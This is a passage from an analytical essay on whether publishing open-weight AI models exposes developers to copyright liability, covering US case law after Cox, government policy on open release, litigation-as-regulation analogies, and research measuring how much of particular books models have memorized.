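I expect judges to let plaintiffs narrow the question this way for scripts but not for weights. A novelist could argue that a model's other abilities are irrelevant because the part that recites her book has no use except to copy it. But a script is a separate file that NVIDIA could have left out, whereas nobody can simply cut a memorized chapter out of the weights before release. The argument would also undo *Sony*, where the Court considered everything people did with the machine, not just their recording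 of Universal's films. Treating scripts and weights differently would have an odd result: open developers who publish their data-preparation code along with the weights, as the most transparent ones do, would take on a risk that others avoid by publishing only the weights.

Ignored complaints may still matter. Six days after *Cox*, a California judge let a photographer's company sue Twitter, now X, for allegedly ignoring more than 100 takedown notices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the judge distinguished the earlier case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowledge and insufficient action aren't enough, and an appeals court may reject it. If the ruling stands, a site that hosts other people's fine-tunes would have to take complaints seriously. A developer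 could take down its own copy of a model, but not the copies already on thousands of laptops.

### Vicarious liability and the value of losing control

*Cox* did not address vicarious liability, because the Court declined to hear the record companies' appeal on it. The doctrine grew out of the rule that employers are liable for their employees' acts. Courts have extended it to businesses such as entertainment venues, whose owners can be liable for infringing performances, but usually not to landlords who collect rent and have no say in what their tenants do.

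A defendant can be vicariously liable without knowing about the infringement. The required profit can come from infringing material that draws in customers, even if that material accounts for a small part of the business. A flat fee counts against the plaintiff. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Fourth Circuit cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same each month whatever they did online.

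Closed developers are vulnerable on the control requirement for vicarious liability. OpenAI's terms let it suspend anyone who breaks its rules, and Anderson thinks it is open to a vicarious claim if it doesn't use that power fully. Whether closed developers meet the profit requirement is more debatable. A chatbot subscription resembles Cox's flat fee, though a plaintiff could try to prove that some people subscribe to get protected material. Charging per request is worse for the developer. Music publishers suing Anthropic alleged that it "is paid every time" a user asks for their lyrics, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025).

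A company that gives away weights lacks the control, and usually the profit, that vicarious liability requires. Judge Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA for similar reasons, although NVIDIA has many paying customers. The authors suing NVIDIA had shown that it controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using pirated books, or that access to The Pile had attracted any customers. He allowed them to amend the claim.

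Licenses are the weak point in the publisher's defense. BigScience, the research group behind the open model BLOOM, reserved the right to restrict how people use it, and a plaintiff could argue that this gave BigScience the right to stop infringement. But the *Napster* court limited Napster's duty to what its system allowed it to do. A license doesn't let BigScience disable a copy on somebody else's computer, though BigScience could sue the user, as the novelist could.

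### Claims against AI developers before and after Cox

Before *Cox*, plaintiffs mostly tried to show that developers knew what users were doing. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over lyrics from more than 500 songs, and in March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their secondary liability claims. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) explains that the publishers hadn't identified specific infringements by users or shown that Anthropic knew of any. After they refiled, Lee let both claims go ahead in October. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*, the publishers cited Anthropic's guardrails against copyright violations as evidence that it knew about infringement.

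Judge Stein was more receptive to the claims against OpenAI. In April 2025 he let the *New York Times* pursue a contributory claim, and Anderson notes that he distinguished *Sony* partly because OpenAI has an ongoing relationship with its users. In December he allowed the same claim by Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He held that a plaintiff doesn't have to prove knowledge of specific infringements, and that widely publicized examples were enough at that stage. A month earlier, another New York judge let news publishers bring secondary claims against the Canadian developer Cohere. Kadrey's vicarious claim against Meta failed in 2023, but it depended on the rejected theory that everything Llama writes is an adaptation of his books.

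*Cox* removed the basis for most of these claims, as the plaintiffs recognized. In June 2026 the *Times* gave up its contributory claim against OpenAI, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reported. The newspaper tried instead to accuse Microsoft of designing a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models on copyrighted works. In August, Stein refused the change because the newspaper hadn't shown good cause for it. His orders, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), dismissed the old claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again. Ziff Davis can still try to bring such claims over newer models such as o3 and GPT-5, because Stein had put that part of its case on hold.

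Concord and other publishers dropped both secondary claims from their older suit against Anthropic. In a newer suit, they moved the contributory claim from the company to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) suggests that they wanted to focus on the founders' intentions rather than the company's. They also withdrew the vicarious claim from the newer suit, according to AI Musicpreneur, though *Cox* hadn't changed the law on vicarious liability.

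Most of these plaintiffs backed down before a judge had to apply *Cox* to a model's outputs. In *Nazemian*, the two sides did argue over the new test, and the plaintiffs won at that stage.

Losing a secondary claim also hurts a plaintiff less if the defendant's model is closed. Ziff Davis still claims that OpenAI infringes directly through its models' outputs, and OpenAI didn't ask Stein to dismiss that claim. A plaintiff suing over published weights would have no such claim to fall back on.

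### Asking whether a safer design was available

Anderson objects to the incentives this creates. A developer that filters outputs, bans repeat offenders and updates its model maintains a relationship with users that exposes it to vicarious claims, while one that releases the weights and ignores how they are used faces less risk. Building on work by the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer, he would replace the *Sony* rule with one from product liability. In a suit over a dangerous machine, a court may consider whether the manufacturer had a reasonable alternative design, meaning one that was feasible at the time and would have reduced the harm by more than it reduced the machine's usefulness. Menell and Nimmer concluded that Sony would have won under this rule too, because the feasible changes to the Betamax would have hurt lawful users and helped copyright owners little.

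Anderson's version, "RAD-plus", also covers a company's practices. A court could consider whether a developer attacked its own model to find weaknesses, filtered prompts and outputs, cut off repeat infringers, and let outside researchers test the model. A developer that skipped an effective precaution that would barely have reduced the model's usefulness could be liable for its users' infringement, however many lawful uses the model had. He suggests that, in return, Congress could give developers that take reasonable precautions some protection from vicarious claims.

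Anderson concedes that safeguards change quickly and developers are secretive, so a court would struggle to determine which safeguards were available when a model was released. He also concedes that companies might avoid inventing better safeguards for fear that courts would then require them. He thinks this worry is stronger for copyright than for ordinary product safety, because people want safe products, but some would rather have a chatbot that infringes. He is less worried that liability would slow AI development, because the leading developers have so much money. This reasoning is more convincing for OpenAI than for a university that publishes weights.

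A more basic difficulty for open models is that most of his precautions work only if the developer runs the model. A court applying the test strictly might decide that the reasonable alternative to publishing weights is not publishing them, and then every open release would fail. Some precautions still work after users download the weights. Developers can remove duplicate texts from the training data, which reduces memorization, and check the model for memorized books before releasing it. Limiting the test to such steps would be fairer to open developers, but it would catch fewer infringements.

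Before *Cox*, Anderson thought judges were more likely than Congress to abandon the *Sony* rule. Lower courts can hardly do so now, because Justice Thomas in *Cox* limited contributory liability to inducing infringement or providing a service tailored to it, and repeated that failing to prevent infringement is not enough. Congress still could, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that it might define material contribution or set the level of knowledge required.

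### A recorder with a film inside

All of these precedents concern companies sued over what their customers did. Sony sold a recorder and Cox provided an internet connection, but neither supplied the films or songs. A shop that sold Betamaxes with a pirated film inside would have infringed by selling the film, even though the recorder had other uses. If a court finds that a model's weights contain a novel, as the Munich court found of song lyrics, the publisher would be in the same position as that shop, and *Sony* and *Cox* would be no defense.

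Stein's December 2025 ruling includes a simpler example. OpenAI had posted a sample of WebText, one of its training datasets, on GitHub under a license that let anyone copy and redistribute it. Ziff Davis said the sample contained the full text of hundreds of its articles without their copyright notices, and sued under a separate law against distributing works with those notices removed. The sample was ordinary text, so nobody had to argue about whether it contained the articles. Stein held that Ziff Davis had plausibly alleged distribution, and whether the dataset also had lawful uses played no part in his reasoning.

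## Views on whether courts should be settling open release

A ruling that weights are copies of books would restrict the publication of AI models. The US government has considered restricting it for other reasons, mainly national security, but has so far decided not to.

### What governments have decided

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report covered large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. NTIA weighed the developer's loss of control after release against wider participation in research, less market control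 by a few large companies, and privacy for people who run a model on their own machines.

NTIA asked how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government not restrict release for now, track measures such as how far open models lag behind closed ones, and stay ready to act. The agency admitted that, under this plan, evidence of danger might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model. The report's main headings were public safety, geopolitics, social harms, and competition and research, with none for copyright.

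President Trump revoked Biden's order, and his administration went further in favor of open models. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), argues that open models let start-ups build without depending on a closed provider and let organizations with sensitive data run models privately. It also argues that academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan leaves the decision to release "fundamentally up to the developer". Its measures are modest, mostly cheaper access to computing power for academics and start-ups.

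Most of the strongest open models are now Chinese, and that has shaped US policy in 2026. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August the White House was planning a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Two months later, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, customizable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees think this is dangerous, and their first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

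None of these measures settles whether publishing weights infringes copyright. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress from March 2026, takes the position that training on copyrighted works is lawful. Because others disagree, the administration "supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue" and wants Congress to do nothing that would affect how judges rule on fair use. The framework says Congress could let rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, but shouldn't decide when a license is required. It discusses training and infringing outputs, but not whether a model can itself be a copy, which is the question that matters most to open developers.

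In September the Justice Department filed a 20-page statement in the case against OpenAI, urging Judge Stein to find that training is fair use. The department argued that requiring paid licenses would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The filing surprised key agencies, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn 2026). Legislators usually weigh competitiveness, but the administration had asked Congress not to act and then raised the issue with a judge.

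The European Union has legislated on open release through its AI Act, passed in 2024. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Under the copyright policy, developers must respect authors who have opted out of text and data mining. Developers who release a model under a free and open license, with the weights and architecture public, don't have to write the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary because, according to the Act's preamble, an open license doesn't necessarily reveal what a developer trained on or how it respected copyright.

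The exemption is narrow, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't count a license as open if it restricts who may use the model. Meta's Llama license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama probably doesn't qualify. Some Chinese developers may lose the exemption for the same reason, since the House committees report that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The Act also doesn't settle whether weights are a copy, so judges have had to decide that in Europe too, including in Munich.

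### Free copies are still copies

Rights holders seldom argue about open models as such. They make much the same complaint against Meta and OpenAI, that each company copied books without a license and built a product that competes with those books. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the company sells access to the model or gives it away.

The statute supports them, because the exclusive rights to copy and distribute a work don't depend on price. In 1994 federal prosecutors charged David LaMacchia, an MIT student who ran an online bulletin board where people swapped commercial software for free. They had to use a fraud law, because criminal copyright law then applied only to infringement for profit, and the judge dismissed the case. Congress responded in 1997 by making it a crime to willfully distribute enough copyrighted material, even for free. Civil liability had never required a profit.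 Giving a model away may help its publisher argue fair use, since courts ask whether a use is commercial, but it doesn't exempt the publisher from copyright law.

A novelist might even prefer to deal with a closed developer. She could license her books for a share of revenue, audit the company and end the agreement. Once a model's weights are published, she has nobody to bill and no way to stop their use. The Human Consent Foundation and the Creative Artists Agency filed a brief in the OpenAI case, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh. Hendrix reports that the brief argued that licenses for AI training are workable. That is easier to believe for a company with subscribers than for a university that wants to publish a model, because the university would have to pay in advance for every copy anyone might ever make.

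Rights holders can argue that courts are only applying the law Congress wrote, and that anyone who wants an exemption for open models should ask Congress for one. The AI Act supports this argument, since European legislators who wanted to favor open models still held them to copyright. The argument is less persuasive on whether weights are copies, because the wording of section 101 doesn't settle that question.

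### A penalty for publishing

Cooper, Lemley and seven co-authors (2025) tested how much of 200 books they could extract from open models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, and they see "no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly" than closed ones. Courts tend to be lenient about copies that a company uses only internally, so a company that publishes its model faces more liability than one that keeps it, even if their training was identical. Yet readers gain little from being able to extract a book from a language model, because there are easier ways to pirate it.

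At least one policy reason supports the other side, though. An open developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. How much that matters depends on whether anyone uses those copies to get the novel.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that policymakers could shield models from being declared unlawful copies, but might offer less protection to a developer who made training choices known to increase memorization, such as deliberately repeating particular books in the data. This would reward open developers for taking care before release.

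The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, relies on the tool argument. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, welcomed the *Cox* ruling as a clear test for AI companies and said of language models, "They are not infringement machines". Her interviewer, Drew Clark, objected that it strains common sense to blame the user instead of the model that holds "that repository of data". McSherry answered that people use all kinds of tools to make copies. Her answer is good if the weights are only a tool, but Clark is right if they contain the book.

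Defenders of open release also point to benefits that never come up in a copyright claim. The law professors Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and a test in which Llama 3.1 did as well as leading proprietary AI at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston hospital. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights and cited lower costs across industries. DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly on public data about proteins, so a ruling about novels would hardly affect it, but such a ruling could decide whether hospitals get another open model like Llama.

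Defenders of open release object to a particular result more than to courts deciding the question. The EFF, Public Knowledge and two library associations filed briefs supporting OpenAI, a mostly closed developer, because a ruling that training is fair use would help open developers too. Some proposals for Congress would leave the copyright risk unchanged. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes letting leading AI companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they promise to publish capable models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A company that accepted would commit to a series of releases, each of which could lead to a copyright suit.

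### Lawsuits as the restraint that exists

People who think open release is dangerous might welcome copyright suits for the same reason its defenders object to them. Hardly anyone defends this position in print, at least for copyright, and it is mostly an inference from the lack of other restraints. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump instead. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how states and private litigants went ahead without Congress. Florida, for example, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But Florida's demand was about safety rather than copyright, and the roundup doesn't recommend copyright suits as a substitute.

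The closest scholarly argument is a 2024 proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to make AI developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause. Courts could add punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed a risk of catastrophe, since nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe itself. A developer would therefore pay more for taking bigger risks, whereas in a copyright case the amount depends largely on how many works it infringed.

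Copyright's advantage as a restraint is timing. Khawam (2026), discussing export rules in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A restraint therefore has to work mostly before release, and the threat of a copyright suit does, because a company's lawyers can advise against publishing.

Copyright restrains the wrong thing, because it judges a model by what was copied rather than by how dangerous the model is. A company could train a model on licensed and public-domain text, publish it, and owe novelists nothing even if the model was very good at breaking into computers, while a harmless model that memorized a few hundred poems could be unlawful. The House committees' main worry about hacking is an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which would pose the same danger if Zhipu had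 never copied a book. The committees say users can strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

### Tobacco and guns

Americans argued about "regulation through litigation" in the late 1990s, mostly over cigarettes. Congress had given no agency clear power to regulate them, and a major tobacco bill died in the Senate in 1998. Starting with Mississippi in 1994, states had sued the manufacturers for the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising. Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009, so for a decade the settlement partly substituted for regulation.

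The tobacco suits, unlike legislators, forced cigarette makers to hand over millions of pages of internal documents, which revealed how much the companies had known about addiction and disease. Copyright suits have forced disclosure on a smaller scale. Kadrey's case against Meta brought out internal messages about downloading pirated books, which no US statute would have made the company publish. Suits can also compensate people, as when Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its pirated copies.

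The tobacco settlement was harder on people who took no part in negotiating it. Manufacturers raised prices by about 45 cents a pack within days, so smokers paid much of the cost. The economist Kip Viscusi called it a tax that no legislature had voted for. Robert Reich, who had been Clinton's labor secretary, complained in 2000 that such lawsuits went around the democratic process. Small cigarette makers that hadn't signed could have undercut those that had, so the states passed laws requiring those that hadn't signed to pay into escrow accounts.

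A court order against Meta wouldn't bind Alibaba, so American companies could download Qwen instead unless somebody also sued Alibaba successfully. Outsiders can send the judge their views, as they did with the 56 briefs in the OpenAI case, but briefs can't turn a copyright claim into a decision about national security or the cost of software. The Supreme Court acknowledged in its Betamax ruling that Congress is better able to accommodate "the varied permutations of competing interests" that a new technology brings.

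The suits against gun makers went worse for the plaintiffs. Starting in 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and about thirty other local governments sued over the costs of shootings. Most lost or gave up. Smith & Wesson agreed in 2000 to change its guns and its sales practices, and gun owners boycotted it. In 2005 Congress barred most such suits, and Mexico's claim failed under that law in the 2025 case Justice Sotomayor relied on. Lawsuits can provoke legislators into protecting the defendants. In its framework, the White House already asks Congress to stop states from penalizing AI developers for what other people do with their models, and a law shielding weights from copyright claims would go further in that direction.

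Tobacco and gun lawsuits also had an advantage over copyright lawsuits as regulation, because the states and cities sued over the deaths and illnesses they wanted to reduce. Novelists are suing over unlicensed copying, so a judge could apply copyright law correctly and still make AI misuse more or less likely by accident.

### Where evidence could change minds

Each position depends partly on facts, though no measurement will settle whether judges or legislators ought to decide. Rights holders have a much stronger case if ordinary users can get long passages out of popular open models than if only specialists can, and only from a few famous books. The defenders, who say copyright penalizes publication, assume that developers would respond by keeping their weights private. Developers might instead remove duplicates from their training data, buy licenses or publish from another country, and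 a large company might respond differently from a university.

The case for lawsuits as a restraint on open release depends on more assumptions. The suits would have to stop the releases that help attackers, including Chinese ones, and not just the American releases that are easiest to sue over. Courts would need remedies that take effect before the weights have spread. And having fewer open models would have to prevent more harm than it causes by leaving security teams and safety researchers with less to work with.

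## How much copyrighted text the weights contain

Researchers have tested whether open-weight models contain particular novels. In the most detailed experiment on books, Cooper and colleagues found that one Meta model had memorized nearly all of a few famous novels, while most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The results so far support neither the plaintiffs' description of language models as giant copying machines nor the defendants' claim that the weights hold only statistical correlations.

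### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

In the standard test, researchers split a 100-token passage from a book into two halves of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, each. They give the model the first half and calculate how likely it is to continue with exactly the second half.

They don't have to run the model thousands of times to find out. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can look up the probability of the token that really comes next in the book, carry on as if the model had picked it, and look up the one after that. Multiplying the 50 probabilities gives the chance that the model writes the whole second half word for word:

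p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent, its chance of producing all 50 tokens of the passage is 0.9 to the 50th power, about 0.5 percent, or once in 200 tries. At 50 percent per token, which would still be high for ordinary prose, the passage comes out about once in a quadrillion tries. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the chance of producing it is at least 0.1 percent. To reach that threshold, a model has to average about 87 percent per token, which it almost never does with text it hasn't memorized.

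Older tests checked only whether a model's single most likely continuation matched the book, so they missed a lot of text that the model could reproduce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. An early Llama model's most likely continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's sentence, so the older tests would not have flagged it, but the model would write his exact words about 14 percent of the time.

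Short matches can overstate memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia articles. Given 50 tokens of an article from its training data, the model produced the next 10 tokens verbatim 7.5 percent of the time. The rate was about 1.8 percent for articles written after its training ended, which it can't have memorized. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable English. With 50-token continuations, the false matches almost disappeared.

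They also tried another research group's method, which counts a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model write it. The method worked equally well on Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take and on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

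Cooper and colleagues took 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection inside The Pile. They picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the authors suing Meta. They expected models to memorize more of popular books, so the sample probably overstates how much of a typical book a model has memorized.

The researchers tested 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every 10 characters. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 tests. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book inside at least one passage the model would reproduce at a given rate. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 open-weight models, which took 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU).

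Two controls support the method. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only passages that appear widely online, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. When tested on four books published in 2025, the Llama models reproduced the copyright notices and some popular quotations, but none of the authors' own prose.

The table shows the coverage Cooper and colleagues found for two of the books. A column headed "1 in 10" counts only passages that the model would write at least once in ten tries.

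| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 10 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on both books. Results for most of the 200 books resemble those for *Sandman Slim*. The models reproduced little of *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man* beyond the copyright notices. Llama 3.1 70B is the outlier, covering about 49 percent of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1 percent threshold, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B cover 4 and 6 percent. Larger models generally memorize more than smaller ones, and within Meta's family newer versions memorized more than older ones.

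Averages don't show how much of a particular book a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and a defendant could truthfully quote that figure even though the model contains practically all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

High coverage doesn't mean that a person could extract the whole book at once, because the test supplies 50 real tokens from the book each time, so someone copying the book this way would already need half the text. To find out whether the model could reproduce the book without that help, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it repeatedly generate the most likely continuation, using its own output as the next prompt. Their only other help was to type the next chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The result matched the 304-page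 *Harry Potter* book at 99.2 percent. Many of the differences were in spacing or American spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, though Lemley and Cooper say that the same code produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from the novel's first sentence.

Most books by the authors suing Meta were hardly memorized, with exceptions such as Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. This variation makes class actions harder, because a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. Judges generally refuse to let such a case proceed if the important facts differ between members, and here the amount memorized differs even between two books by Coates.

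### Newer methods and newer models

The figures above are only for verbatim text, but copyright also covers copies with small changes. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token passage, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.4 percent to 2.6 percent. The share was 0.6 percent under the old single-answer test, so the estimate for the same model varied about fourfold with the method.

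The July 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues also replaces the uniform 0.1 percent threshold with one set separately for each book. They compared each book with a later one by the same author that the model couldn't have seen. For *The Hunger Games* they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in these later books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the pair. A passage from the older book is therefore evidence of memorization if its probability is higher than that of any passage in the later book, even if it is too improbable to ever appear in the model's output.

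By that measure the model has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 tries. At a thousand tries a second, producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about seven times the age of the universe. A plaintiff could accurately cite 68.5 percent, and a defendant 12.3 percent.

All 14 models in the 200-book experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and there is much less evidence on newer ones. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three fully open models, including OLMo 3 32B and Comma, which was trained only on openly licensed text. The developers had published the training data, so the researchers could search all of it for every output, including 52 terabytes for OLMo 3. When they prompted the models with the opening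 of a training document, between 0.14 and 0.52 percent of outputs were verbatim copies at least 50 tokens long. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the figure was at most 0.03 percent.

This supports the defendants' claim that people seldom run into memorized text by accident, with one exception. When given no prompt or a single common word, the models often copied as much as they did when prompted with a training document, though most of the copied text was software licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the data. The experiment provides little evidence about novels because it sampled whole datasets and did not test particular books. Barmina and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't show that a given document is safe.

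*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) did test books on DeepSeek-V3.1, a leading open-weight model of 2025, but its main result is disputed. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 and two closed models on some authors' books, then asked for passages from books left out of the fine-tuning. They concluded that the models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, replies that the researchers counted any run of five matching words, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" counts as memorized, and that they searched outputs totaling about 100 times the length of the book. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the passages, so they may have given away some of the wording.

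Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine, and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could expose a great deal of hidden text. But Cooper objects that this paper doesn't show how much, and went public because plaintiffs and would-be plaintiffs had asked about citing the paper in court.

Closed systems memorize books too, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes. There is too little evidence on the strongest open-weight models of 2026 to say whether they memorize books more or less than Llama 3.1 70B does.

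### A legal test based on effort

Under Lemley and Cooper's test, a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it takes little effort. They think this is the most likely reading of current law, but they find it unsatisfying as policy. Three works in the same model show how the test would apply.

The first *Harry Potter* book is easy to extract from Llama 3.1 70B, and the extracted text is the same on every run. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the book, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for one.

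Suppose a model can produce each passage of a novel about once in 1,000 tries. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably doesn't contain a copy, because the text is created only when someone gets lucky. Recovering the book this way would also be impractical. An 80,000-word novel has about 2,200 passages of 37 words. Someone who used half of them as prompts would need about a million tries to get the other half, and would need a copy of the book to recognize the right answers.

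But text that a model has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of generating may still be easy to extract. A model spreads its probability over a vast number of possible continuations, so one with a 0.1 percent chance may still be the most likely. A program that searches for the most likely text, as the researchers' did for *Harry Potter*, would then find it on the first attempt. Lemley and Cooper say this happens in many cases. If it happens with the novel, the novel can be extracted as *Harry Potter* was, so a court would need to know which search methods the expert witness had tried.

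Lemley and Cooper did not extract the text of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from Llama, so by their test, publishing the weights doesn't distribute the novel. Kadrey could still object to the copies Meta made while collecting and preparing its training data.

Many real cases fall between these examples, because a model may hold only a few scenes of a book. A partial copy can infringe, so a court would have to apply the test to passages. The test would then cover many more books than the handful that a model can reproduce from start to finish.

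The most serious objection is that the answer can change while the file stays the same. Prompts of 50 tokens recover about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while prompts of 800 tokens (about 600 words of the novel) recover nearly 80 percent. Lemley and Cooper expect future methods to recover more than today's. A developer could therefore test a model carefully, publish it, and learn two years later that it had been distributing a novel all along. Its good faith would not be an excuse. A judge could avoid this by considering only methods available at release, but the statute contains no such limit.

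The test also fits the science poorly. Lemley and Cooper insist that a memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it, but their legal test depends on how hard the text is to extract, and it has no fixed cutoff. For comparison, the Munich court found a copy of a song that GEMA had needed 176 prompts to extract.

A large company could test a model on all of Books3, which partly answers the objection that no developer can test every work. Lemley and Cooper point out that testing about 0.1 percent of Books3, itself a small part of Llama's training data, took more than a year of GPU time. But the experiments averaged about three GPU hours per book and model, so testing one model on all of Books3 would take roughly 25,000 GPU days, or less than a month on 1,000 GPUs. The largest models would take longer, but starting a test every 200 characters instead of every 10 would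 cut the work by a factor of 20. The cost is still a barrier for a university, and testing the rest of the training data is a problem for everybody, as is the need to hold a copy of every book tested.

Some readers will also distrust the test because Lemley used to represent AI companies in these suits, though he says he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper worked for Microsoft, a defendant in the *New York Times* case, until December 2025. Percy Liang, one of their co-authors on the experiments, co-founded Together AI, which runs open models for customers.

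These ties matter little for the measurements, because the code is public, anyone can download the models, and the *Harry Potter* result is very bad publicity for a developer. The ties matter more for the legal prediction, which would clear most models of containing most books.

### Reducing memorization before release

Repetition is the best-understood cause of memorization. In the 200-book experiment, the seven largest models, which came from several companies, all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain lines widely quoted online. A developer can search its training data for repeated text and delete the extra copies before training.

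Removing duplicates from the training data helps but doesn't solve the problem. A program that looks for identical text won't match the British and American editions of a novel, and thousands of web pages that each quote a different paragraph can add up to a large part of a book. Repetition also doesn't fully explain memorization. The evidence suggests that several companies trained on all of *Harry Potter*, yet Meta's models memorized far more of it than the others did. Something in how Meta trained them probably explains the difference, but Cooper and colleagues can't say what.

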